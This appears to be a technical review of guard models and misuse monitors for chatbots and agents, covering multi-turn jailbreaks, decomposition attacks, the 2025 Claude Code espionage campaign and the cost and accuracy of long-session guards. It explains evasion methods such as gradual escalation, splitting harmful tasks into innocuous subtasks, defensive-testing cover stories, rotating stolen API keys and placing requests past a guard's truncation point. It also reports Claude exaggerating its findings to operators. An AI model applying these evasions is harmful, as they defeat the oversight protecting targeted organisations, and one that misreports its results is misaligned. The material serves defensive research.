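The 0% score is harsh on Prompt Guard, because it looks for attack techniques and a plain harmful question uses none. The CeSIA researchers reply that a deployed filter has to handle every kind of threat. That is reasonable if the operator has no other filter, but many operators would pair Prompt Guard with a content guard such as Llama Guard. Llama Guard 4 is therefore a fairer comparison. The researchers tested it only on plain prompts, and it still did worse than every general model they used as a judge.

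General models can also be poor judges. The Llama chat models failed to answer the classification question more than half the time, so the researchers left them out. Other models often acted against their own verdicts, for example by answering a request they had classified as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large on more than 50%. A separate check can therefore help even when the same model performs it.

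A commenter on the post noted that having a model monitor itself roughly doubles the computation. The researchers answered that critical applications should put robustness ahead of cost. They also acknowledged that vendors may deliberately make guards less sensitive because false alarms can hurt them more than misses. But false alarms account for half of the BELLS score, so a less sensitive guard should not have been at much of a disadvantage.

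### Requests that develop over several turns

BELLS presents one message at a time. Suppose instead that a user asks how banks word their fraud alerts, then requests a sample for staff training, and finally writes, "Make it shorter and remove the training notice." The possible harm lies in the text that "it" refers to, so a guard that reads only the last message finds nothing objectionable and has to pass it. With the whole conversation, a guard can detect that the user now has a usable phishing text, but it still has to judge whether the user's purpose was honest.

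*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a 2024 paper by Li, Han and colleagues, showed that human testers could get past defenses over several turns of conversation. Until then, most defenses had been tested only against automated attacks in a single message.

Later experiments tested whether these attacks work because of their structure or just because the attacker gets more attempts. *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) compared a direct request with two longer approaches. In one, the attacker repeated the refused request with minor rewording. In the other, the attacker began with safe, related topics and gradually moved to more sensitive ones.

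| Target model | Direct request | Repeated request | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

The two longer approaches produced conversations of similar length, so extra attempts explain little of the difference. In a second experiment, the attack succeeded against Llama-3 82% of the time when the preparatory questions became steadily more harmful, 48% when they came in random order and 46% when they all stayed mild. But against Vicuna-7B, questions that all stayed mild worked as well as escalating ones, at 96%, while random order lowered the rate to 24%.

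These experiments measured the main model's refusals and did not test a guard. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues infer that checks on single turns are "structurally insufficient" from how the attacks spread their purpose across turns. Their survey of 45 attack methods also includes attacks that split a task across separate sessions, so even a complete transcript of one session would not be enough to judge the task.

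A prompt-level guard is still suited to some multi-turn attacks. *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) studies attackers who make a complete jailbreak attempt in each message and improve it after every refusal. A guard can judge each of these messages separately, although it won't detect that the attacker is learning from the refusals.

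### How much of the conversation an attack needs

An October 2026 paper provides some support for checking only the most recent messages. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, took multi-turn attacks, removed the earliest user messages and sent the remaining ones, unchanged, in a new conversation. The target model wrote new replies. If the full attack reached a score v and its last k messages reach a score v(k), the effective horizon is

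H = min{k : v(k) ≥ v − ε}

where ε is a small permitted loss. H is therefore the smallest number of final messages that gets the attack about as far as before.

For 111 successful five-turn attacks, H averaged 51% of the messages, or about 2.6 out of five. For two-turn attacks by the same method, the average was 73%. H can only be 50% or 100% of the messages in a two-turn attack, so the last message was enough on its own in about 54% of them. A second attack method averaged 68%, which means the last message was enough in about 64% of its two-turn attacks. In those cases, a guard that read only the last message would have received the whole working attack.

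This weakens the case against short-window checks. It also exposes a problem for guards that add up signs of misuse over a long session, because an attacker who has found the useful messages can resend them in a new conversation with no suspicious history.

A three-message window would still miss part of some five-turn attacks, since 2.6 is only an average. A larger uncertainty is whether a guard would detect the shortened attack, because a few messages may be enough to make the main model comply without being flagged. Wei and colleagues did not test this. In their one defense experiment, they trained the guard with rewards from fewer later turns counting toward each decision. This made little difference once they had adjusted the threshold, and the guard still read the whole conversation.

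Multi-turn attacks also still work against some recent models. In five-turn tests, one automated attack succeeded on 13.8% of harmful requests to GPT-5.6 Luna, 46.5% to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 80.5% to the older Llama-3.3-70B.

### Three ordinary requests that destroy a document

With an agent, the harm may not appear in any text at all. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *STAC*, give an example in which a malicious user wants to destroy a company's patent application. The user makes three requests, each with a plausible reason:

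| Request | Tool call | Copies left |
|---|---|---|
| Compress the document to save space | Create a ZIP archive | 2 |
| Delete the original, since the archive contains everything | Delete one file | 1 |
| Free up disk space by removing old archives | Delete all ZIP files | 0 |

Llama Guard's original policy would not cover this, because none of its six categories concerns the destruction of data. An operator could add such a category, but a guard given only the third request would still have little basis for flagging it, because people routinely delete old archives. The danger is apparent only from the first two calls, which show that one archive holds the last copy.

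Even the full record does not show whether the user is malicious or careless. The system could ask the user to confirm the third call before running it, which would save a careless user's document. A malicious user would confirm it, so the operator would also need a backup or a second person's approval.

Li, He and colleagues generated 483 attacks of this kind, each with two to six tool calls. A GPT-4.1 judge rated fewer than 2% of the attacker's messages harmful, but GPT-4.1 had also planned the attacks, so an independent judge might have rated more of them harmful. The study did not test any guard models. The attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average across eight agents. However, the attackers had detailed information about the tools and data, and the researchers wrote the earlier steps into the conversation history instead of persuading each agent to perform them. The success rate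 was 35.5% on 32 tasks with real file and browser tools, where the attacker had to discover what was there.

Telling the agent to consider the whole history helped only modestly. Without a defense, the attacker's first attempt succeeded 87.4% of the time on GPT-4.1. An instruction to summarize the user's overall intent lowered this rate to 79.3%, and an instruction to weigh harms and benefits before each call lowered it to 58.6%. After two more attempts, the success rate against the harm-benefit instruction rose to 86.7%. Catching such an attack therefore requires a model that both sees the full sequence and recognizes the danger.

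### Guards on complete agent sessions

Researchers have since tested chat guards on full trajectories. *AgentDoG* uses the benchmark *ATBench* (2026). The version tested has 250 safe and 250 unsafe sessions, averaging about nine turns. A session counts as unsafe if any step is unsafe. The table shows the share of unsafe sessions each model caught and the share of safe sessions it flagged, the latter calculated from the published precision.

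| Model | Unsafe sessions caught | Safe sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 16.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 10.8% | 0% |
| PolyGuard | 87.6% | 40% |
| ShieldAgent | 58.4% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2% | 100% |
| QwQ-32B | 28.0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.6% | 18% |
| AgentDoG (4B) | 95.6% | 10% |

Llama Guard 4 caught 41 of the 250 unsafe sessions and raised no false alarms. A lower threshold might have caught more with an acceptable number of false alarms, but the published results give only one setting for each guard. PolyGuard, another specialized guard, caught far more unsafe sessions but would have interrupted two in five safe ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, caught 99.2% of the unsafe sessions, but this result is worthless because it also flagged every safe session.

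The benchmark tests more than misuse detection. Its unsafe sessions include planted instructions, mistakes by the agent and wasteful use of resources, which a content guard is not designed to flag. AgentDoG probably benefited because its developers produced its training data with the same procedure as the benchmark, although with different tools. GPT-5.2 was one of four models whose votes helped set the correct labels. That may have raised its score, but a model from QwQ-32B's family also voted, and QwQ-32B caught only 28.0%.

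General models also did consistently better than specialized guards in a second benchmark, *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 general models and seven guards on more than 1,000 tool-using sessions. A model's results correlated strongly (0.79) with its ability to work with structured data such as JSON, and hardly at all with its resistance to jailbreaks. Accuracy held up in longer sessions and improved in their later stages. Chat guards may therefore struggle more with the format of tool records than with the length of the session.

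The way researchers feed trajectories to these guards fits this explanation. *ToolSafe* (2026) tests Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard by putting the agent's history and proposed tool call into a JSON record, adding the tool descriptions after it, and presenting all of this as the agent's side of the conversation. A guard trained on ordinary chat replies would have seen few inputs like this.

Recorded sessions also cannot show what an agent does after a guard intervenes. *StepGuard* therefore tests each guard inside a running agent as well, measuring both safety and the completion of harmless tasks. These results are more useful to an operator, because an agent may respond to a blocked call by reaching the same result another way.

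Llama Guard's written policy carries over to agents more easily than its training data does. *UniGuard* (2026) describes PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark that pairs each recorded session with a specific policy to test whether the agent violated it. A company could write a rule against deleting the last copy of a file, but a guard would have to track all three tool calls to apply that rule to the patent application.

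## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding agent, and traced it to what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used the agent to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat puts the number at four. Anthropic disclosed the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Like the user who destroyed the patent application with three ordinary requests, the operators split harmful work into plausible pieces, but they made thousands of requests over multiple sessions.

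### How the operators divided the work

The operators built a program that ran the attacks through Claude Code and also used Claude for coordination. After an operator entered a target, the program broke the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. It gave these jobs to separate Claude sub-agents without revealing the wider purpose. The program kept track of the attack, combined results from different sessions and chose the next requests accordingly.

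The operators also used a cover story, claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and telling Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. This probably mattered most for the coordinating instances, which must have received more of the plan than the sub-agents.

People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation and which data to take. In Anthropic's example of an intrusion, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

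### Detection and response

According to Anthropic, the role-play hid the operation long enough for it to begin, but "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. The company did not disclose which system detected it. Two patterns were visible only across multiple requests. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.) Claude also took in far more data than it returned as text, which suggests that it was analyzing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

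Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organizations and the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping early detection of autonomous attacks. It also started work on new ways to investigate large operations spread across many requests.

### Outside doubts

Anthropic did not publish logs or indicators of compromise, such as network addresses, domains and file fingerprints, that other defenders could use to look for the same intruders. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticized this omission in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Dan Tentler, cofounder of the security company Phobos Group, also wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. He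 asked why the models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when other users get flattery and stonewalling.

The 80–90% figure is an estimate of how much of the work Claude did. Tentler asked about it as if it were a compliance rate, but Anthropic did not publish how often Claude refused. The estimate is open to doubt because Anthropic can observe only what happens in Claude. If the operators did much of their work with other tools, the human share was larger than estimated.

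Anthropic told CyberScoop that effective attacks of this kind still need skilled people. Its next major account of such operations, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), includes indicators of compromise for several later cases. Outsiders can use them to check those cases, but not the 2025 campaign.

### Why accurate verdicts are not enough

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a decomposition attack as one in which a user splits a harmful goal h into requests q₁ to q_k such that

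q₁ ∪ … ∪ q_k ⊨ h, but qᵢ ⊭ h for every i

The symbol ⊨ here means "is enough to accomplish". Even a judge that never makes a mistake will pass the whole attack if it reads one request at a time. It will label every qᵢ harmless, because none of them is enough to accomplish h on its own.

Security work makes this worse because attackers and defenders use the same tools. The operators relied mainly on standard open-source testing software, including network scanners and password crackers. The same command to scan a company's server is legitimate if the company hired the tester and usually an attack if it did not. The model can't see the contract, and any user can claim to have one. A filter that blocked all such commands would have hindered the spies, but it would also block the people who test and defend networks. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyze the data from this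 case.

Even proof that a user does legitimate security work would not rule out misuse. In one of the 2026 cases, an extortionist claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he had broken into.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) measured how well harmful tasks get past guards and agents when split into subtasks. Its benchmark, DeCompBench, has 253 harmful tasks, such as falsifying audit logs or invoices, in an environment with working databases, code repositories and file storage. GPT-4o split each task into six subtasks on average. The researchers cleared the agent's conversation after every subtask, as if each came from a different account, so only the changes in the environment connected the subtasks.

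Three guard models, including Llama Guard 4, labeled about 97% of the subtasks benign. These labels were mostly right, as human reviewers agreed with the guards 95–99% of the time in a sample of 150. Six of the seven agents refused 88.3–96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5–16.6% of the split ones. They fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks, compared with 42.7–68.3% of the split ones. When agents failed at split tasks, it was usually because they made a mistake rather than because they refused. However, Kothamasu and colleagues designed the tasks to be easy to split, so these rates may not hold for harmful tasks in general.

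### Adding up weak evidence over an account

The guards flagged about 3% of the subtasks. If flags were independent, a task with six subtasks would have a 17% chance of producing at least one, and a user who attempted 20 such tasks would produce three or four flags on average. No single flag would justify a ban, but several from the same user might justify a closer look if ordinary users trigger fewer.

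Bayes' rule shows how such evidence accumulates:

odds after n requests = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Lᵢ is how many times more likely an attacker is to send request i than an ordinary user is. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker and that each Lᵢ is 1.1. A single request changes almost nothing, but 100 independent requests multiply the odds by about 13,800, which raises the probability of an attacker to 12%. That justifies a human review but not a ban. Real requests are not independent, so the gain would be smaller. If the reviewer is instead trying to distinguish an attacker from an authorized tester who would send the same requests, every Lᵢ is 1 and more requests don't help. The reviewer then needs other evidence, such as who owns the targets.

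Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They generated 4,800 candidate biology questions and kept 50 that safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong, but that strong models without safeguards could answer. In their attack, a weak model with no safeguards splits a question into innocuous parts, asks a strong model about each, and assembles the answer. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. For models that refused less often, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary jailbreaks worked at least as well as splitting.

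Llama Guard 3 barely distinguished the parts of refused questions from the parts of similar questions that models normally answer. Its AUC was 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, and training on examples of the attack raised it to 0.76. Brown and colleagues then used the trained guard to score every prompt from a user and keep the 30 most suspicious in a buffer, which a second model read to judge the user. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The guard was therefore useful for selecting prompts for a better classifier to read together, even though it classified single prompts poorly.

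A simpler version that kept only the latest prompts failed when the attacker added harmless ones, because these pushed out the revealing prompts. The buffer keeps suspicious prompts however old they are. Adding enough harmless prompts still caused many more false alarms, probably because those with unusually high scores took up more of the buffer's 30 places.

### Monitors that read the whole sequence

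Another approach is to read a session in order and update the verdict at each step. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed this kind of sequential monitor in 2025, along with DecomposedHarm, a set of tasks split into sequences of requests. Pramod and colleagues had Gemma 4, an open Google model, turn 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences from that set into full agent sessions. The harmful sequences have a median of seven requests.

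They also measured whether a monitor's first alarm came at a useful time, after the agent first committed to a harmful act but before it completed the user's goal. The table shows results with Gemma 4 as the monitor. In the last two columns, false alarms are limited to 10% of harmless sessions.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful sessions caught | First alarm at a useful time |
|---|---|---|---|
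| The agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation so far | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's current action, with the conversation as context | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Relevant quotations extracted from the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Monitors given more context caught more attacks, but the one that judged the whole conversation usually raised the alarm too early. Some early alarms came at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In a live agent, such an alarm would stop a session before the user had done anything wrong.

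The monitor in the first row, which judges one message at a time, appears to succeed partly because it reads the agent's messages, and many of these sessions contain an openly harmful step before the last one. In one, the agent sends a phishing email and collects passwords well before it emails the stolen data to the attacker. A more careful user would avoid such a step or move it to another session. The monitor also has an advantage it would not have had against the espionage group, because all the requests in each test arrive in one conversation.

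False alarms are a bigger obstacle to deployment. Flagging 10% of harmless sessions is far too many for a service with millions of users. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28–48% of the sessions in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step.

### Summaries of sessions and accounts

Anthropic had started to monitor whole accounts before the espionage campaign. It released a feature in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard, and expected some misuse to be visible only in aggregate. A request to click a button on a website, for example, could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe the system that the company built for this:

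1. A model summarizes each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred. The summary covers the user's intent and any effects in the real world.
2. A model reads up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions.
3. Human reviewers read the most worrying reports and check the cited interactions, along with a random sample, before taking action.

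The instructions list known harms but also tell the model to flag anything else clearly harmful. This allowed the system to catch attempts to buy components for explosives, although the list did not mention them. Reviewers rated 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge harm. Sumers and colleagues published no error rates for the reports on whole accounts, which matter more here.

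The method supplements ordinary classifiers but has its own weaknesses. Because it reviews a finished record, it comes too late to stop the first harmful action. A summary of the user's intent may also repeat the user's cover story. A hundred summaries would then all describe authorized testing, and the reviewer would have to notice that the supposed clients included several governments.

Anthropic has since also used account summaries to study attackers. It banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and summarized each account's activity. Anthropic concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how they orchestrate their work, not in technical skill. It updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users, so its checks on individual exchanges now use patterns found across accounts.

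### How far the method had spread by September 2026

Anthropic writes in its September 2026 report that the 2025 group's way of working "has now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". The report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of these operations used public software such as PentAGI, which reproduces much of what the 2025 group had to build for itself.

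| Operators | Organizations targeted | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian espionage group | More than 20 | Took mail from at least eight organizations |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 | Took student data and government records on citizens |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | Gained internal access to at least 14 |
| Russian-speaking criminal group | About 30 AI companies in four days | Stole AI access keys from one vendor; failed to reach an unreleased Claude model |

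Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they show that very different attackers can work this way, but they don't show how common this is. None of the cyber cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models. The attackers mostly used familiar techniques, such as phishing and stolen passwords, and people still chose the targets. AI mainly reduced the labor. One intruder went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

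Several groups also evaded account-level monitoring by stealing API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use Claude, and running their attacks through them. The hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys and rotated between them, so his requests were mixed with those of the rightful owners. A buffer like the one Brown and colleagues tested would split his suspicious prompts among several customers and dilute them with legitimate traffic. It might also lead the operator to ban a victim. To follow such an attacker, investigators have to connect sessions by shared targets, tools and network addresses rather than by account.

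## The cost of running a guard model over a long agent session

In Pramod and colleagues' tests, the monitors that read the whole conversation caught the most harmful sessions, but those sessions had a median of only seven requests. Mia and colleagues point out that an agent may incur a defense's overhead at every planning, tool-use and verification step. Suppose a coding agent works through 200 steps, and each adds 2,000 tokens of messages, tool calls and tool results, for a total of 400,000 tokens. The operator wants a guard model to check every step before the agent carries it out.

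### Reading the record once or 200 times

If the guard re-reads the whole record every time, it reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 400,000 at the last. The total is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 2,000 × 200 × 201 / 2 = 40.2 million tokens

or about 100 times the length of the record. This total grows with the square of the number of steps, so a 400-step session would take about 160 million tokens. A guard that reads each new part only once reads 400,000 tokens. At an illustrative price of $0.20 per million tokens, re-reading costs $8.04 and reading once costs 8 cents.

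A guard can read each part of the record once and still take the earlier parts into account. When a language model processes a token, it computes two lists of numbers for it at each layer, a key and a value, which the model uses to retrieve information about that token when it processes later ones. In the usual design, these depend only on the token and the text before it, so they stay the same as the record grows. The operator can therefore store them in a KV cache, and at each step the model processes only the 2,000 new tokens. The model still has to compare the new tokens with everything in the cache, so late steps take more computation than early ones.

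The cache also takes up memory. Llama 3.1 8B, on which Meta built Llama Guard 3, needs about 131 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision. At that rate, a cache for 400,000 tokens would take up 52 gigabytes, and the operator would have to keep it available while the agent waited for its tools.

A separate guard can't use the main model's cache, because its weights produce different keys and values. It can keep a cache of its own, provided that the beginning of its input doesn't change. Llama Guard's format puts the policy before the conversation, so a new step leaves the earlier text unchanged, and the guard has to process only that step and the short closing instructions. The cache is invalidated whenever a sliding window drops the oldest step or the agent software replaces a long history with a summary.

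Caching saves less if the operator rents the guard from a service that charges for cached tokens. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, re-reading the example session would cost as much as 4.4 million tokens at full price, 11 times the number in the record.

A linear probe is a very small classifier that uses the main model's internal activations, so it doesn't need to process the text again. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues explain in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a prompt classifier can share the main model's computation because both process the same text. A separate model has to do its own computation, and screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku added about 25% to the running cost.

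More elaborate probes don't need to go back over old text either. An attention probe gives each token j a score sⱼ, which determines its weight, and a value vⱼ. After n tokens, its output is

Aₙ = Σ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ / Σ exp(sⱼ), with both sums running from j = 1 to n

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) shows that the system can update this output token by token without a KV cache for the probe. Each new token adds one term to each sum, so the system only needs to store two running totals.

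### False alarms over 200 checks

If a session has 200 independent checks, each with probability p of raising a false alarm, the share of harmless sessions with at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰.

| False-positive rate per check | Harmless sessions interrupted |
|---|---|
| 1% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 18% |
| 0.05% | 9.5% |
| 0.005% | 1% |

To interrupt only 1% of harmless sessions, the guard could raise no more than one false alarm in 20,000 checks. An operator would need to run about 60,000 independent harmless checks without an alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate was that low.

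Real checks, like the windows of a perplexity filter, are not independent. Successive checks often read much of the same text, and work on a password tool or a hospital database can look suspicious at every step. False alarms therefore cluster in certain sessions, and fewer sessions have a false alarm than the formula predicts. With a rate of 0.1% per check, the share of interrupted sessions could be at most 20%, and as low as 0.1% if the same few sessions caused an alarm at every step.

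*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured how false alarms accumulate as texts get longer. The researchers split harmless texts into windows of 512 words and counted a false alarm if a guard flagged any window. The average rate for six guards rose from 14% with one window to 22% with eight and 35% with 64. If each window had an independent 14% chance of being flagged, the rate with 64 windows would have been nearly 100%. The rate grew slowly partly because most of the longer texts consisted of Wikipedia passages that several guards had already judged safe, whereas an agent's logs and scripts have not been screened this way.

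An operator can also set the threshold for whole sessions instead of single checks. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, recorded the highest score in each harmless session,

Mᵢ = max Sᵢ,ₜ over all steps t

and chose a threshold that only a small share of these maxima exceeded. This method doesn't require the checks within a session to be independent. On new sessions from the benchmark used to set the threshold, the guard flagged 3.7% of the harmless ones. The percentages fit a set of 27, so this was a single session. With the same threshold, it flagged 9.8–29.4% of the harmless sessions in three other benchmarks. The operator therefore has to set the threshold on sessions like its own, including in length, because a longer session has more opportunities to reach a high score.

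### Delay

If an agent must wait 100 milliseconds for a check before each step, the checks add 20 seconds over 200 steps. This matters little in a task that takes an hour, but many guards are slower. The table shows published times per check multiplied by 200. The StepGuard time comes from its own study, and Lin and colleagues measured the others on four benchmarks. GuardAgent turns safety requirements into checks on each action, and SafePred uses a language model to predict an action's consequences.

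| Guard | Time per check | Added over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 0.02–0.03 s | 3–7 s |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.13–0.45 s | 26–89 s |
| StepGuard | 0.60 s | 2 min |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 0.85–1.18 s | 3–4 min |
| GuardAgent | 5.3–7.0 s | 18–23 min |
| SafePred | 7.3–19.4 s | 24–65 min |

These estimates are rough because the two studies may have used different hardware and because a guard that re-reads the record slows down as the session grows. How much the delay matters also depends on how long the agent itself takes. In *StepGuard*, the guard took 7.24% of total time on tasks averaging 4.22 tool calls. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tested agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, the three slowest guards made safe tasks take about 5, 15 and 20 times as long.

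### Sessions longer than the guard's window

A guard with an 8,000-token window can process only 2% of the example session at a time. Even gpt-oss-safeguard, with a limit of about 131,000 tokens, could process only a third. The table compares four ways to use the smaller window, assuming a 1,000-token running summary and 20 risky actions out of 200.

| Strategy | Tokens the guard reads | What it misses |
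|---|---|---|
| Truncation to the first 8,000 tokens | 8,000 | Everything after step 4 |
| Sliding window over the last 8,000 tokens | 1.6 million | Connections between distant steps |
| Running summary, updated at every step | 600,000, plus 200,000 written | Details that seemed unimportant at the time |
| The last 8,000 tokens, before risky actions only | 160,000 | Earlier context, and harm from actions not considered risky |

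Truncating a guard's input can look better in a test than it would be in an agent. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, studied a guard that compares each input with 100 labeled examples. One of its two parts reads only the first 256 tokens. That part still worked fairly well on long harmful prompts, with an AUC of 0.76–0.81, because the harmful material ran through the whole prompt. In another test, the guard had to judge whether an answer agreed with a long preceding passage, and truncation always removed the answer from inputs over 1,000 tokens. An attacker who knows about the truncation can put the harmful request after the cutoff.

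A sliding window covers every step but can separate steps that are harmful only in combination. For example, if the request to compress the patent application comes at step 10, the request to delete the original at step 60, and the request to delete all archives at step 190, no four-step window contains more than one of them.

A running summary can connect distant steps if it keeps the right details. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested MAGE, a guard that updates a fixed-size written memory during the session, in *TRACE*. Its safety score fell from about 78% to 55% as the context grew to more than 8,000 words. Their own method, TRACE, compresses the complete record and then rereads it alongside the compressed version. Its score fell only from about 79% to 76%. MAGE has to select details before their importance is clear, and when the agent compresses a document at step 10, nothing marks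 that step as important. But TRACE needs the complete record, so running it at every step without a cache would again take 40.2 million tokens.

DreamGuard also carries information forward, but as a fixed-size list of numbers that a small neural network updates at each step, which is why it is so fast. Without that part, it flagged 73.7% of the harmless sessions in one benchmark, compared with 9.8% for the full version.

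Checking only before risky actions reduces both false interruptions and delay. Twenty independent checks with a 0.1% false-positive rate would interrupt about 2% of harmless sessions, and at 100 milliseconds each they would add two seconds. The false-positive rate per check may be higher, however. In the test of embodied agents, Llama Guard's false-positive rate was 18.4% when it checked the agent's plans and 2.7% when it checked the input. The researchers suggest that concrete actions look more dangerous out of context.

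Another option is to keep every tool call and leave out the results, which are often much longer. If a call averages 40 tokens, all 200 fit into the 8,000-token window, including the three in the patent example. But the guard would then receive none of what the agent read in files or on web pages.

### Accuracy on long inputs

A guard can miss harmful text even when the whole record fits in its window. Chen and colleagues hid short harmful texts among Wikipedia passages and tested 15 guards, counting strict and loose settings separately. On average, detection fell from 76% at 256 words to 25% at 32,768 words. The guards differed widely:

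| Guard | Caught at 256 words | At 4,096 words | At 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |

Length alone explains only part of this. When the researchers filled the text with copies of the harmful passage, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss in the main test therefore came from the harmless text around the passage, much as harmless text lowers the average in a perplexity filter. The guards also did worse when the passage was in the middle, where detection was 31 points lower than at the ends on prompts of 16,384 words. When the filler was source code, detection by six guards similarly fell from 84% to 49%.

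Splitting the text into windows recovered much of the loss. At 32,768 words, it raised the average F1 score, which unlike the F2 score weights precision and recall equally, from 40% to about 77%. A version that adjusted the window to the length of the text raised the false-positive rate across all lengths from 17% to 29% and made the guards process 1.4 to 2.9 times as many tokens. The test put each harmful passage in one place, so windows would help less against harm spread over many steps. The longest texts were also only about a tenth as long as the example session.

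Ronchetti found that part of the problem was that the input and the guard's examples differed in length. On long harmful prompts, the part of the guard that reads a language model's activations had an AUC of only 0.55. Longer examples raised this to 0.72, and also scoring the text in windows raised it to 0.83.

Results on short sessions are a poor basis for choosing a guard for long ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on generated agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions lost up to 39 points as the sessions grew longer, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to 9. The average over all seven declined smoothly, which hid this difference.

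### Google's probes for Gemini

In January 2026 Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on shorter inputs, then tested them on very long ones made of code repositories with a harmful or harmless request added. The harmless test inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For comparison, they prompted Gemini models to classify the same inputs.

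| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe using the mean over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest token scores | 9.5% | 0% | 82.1% |
| Probe using the highest 10-token averages | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
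| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

Averaging a probe's scores over 900,000 tokens hides a short harmful request. Using the highest token scores prevents this but creates 900,000 chances for a false alarm, so one version flagged 82.1% of the harmless inputs. The researchers' preferred probe takes a weighted average over every run of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. This reduces the influence of a single odd token and keeps the surrounding code from diluting the request. Training on long inputs also worked, but it increased the training cost 22-fold because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory.

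Another advantage of taking a maximum is that the score never falls as an agent's session grows. Checking the score at all 200 steps therefore flags the same sessions as checking the complete record once with the same threshold, so the repeated checks add no false alarms. The operator still has to measure the false alarm rate on full-length sessions.

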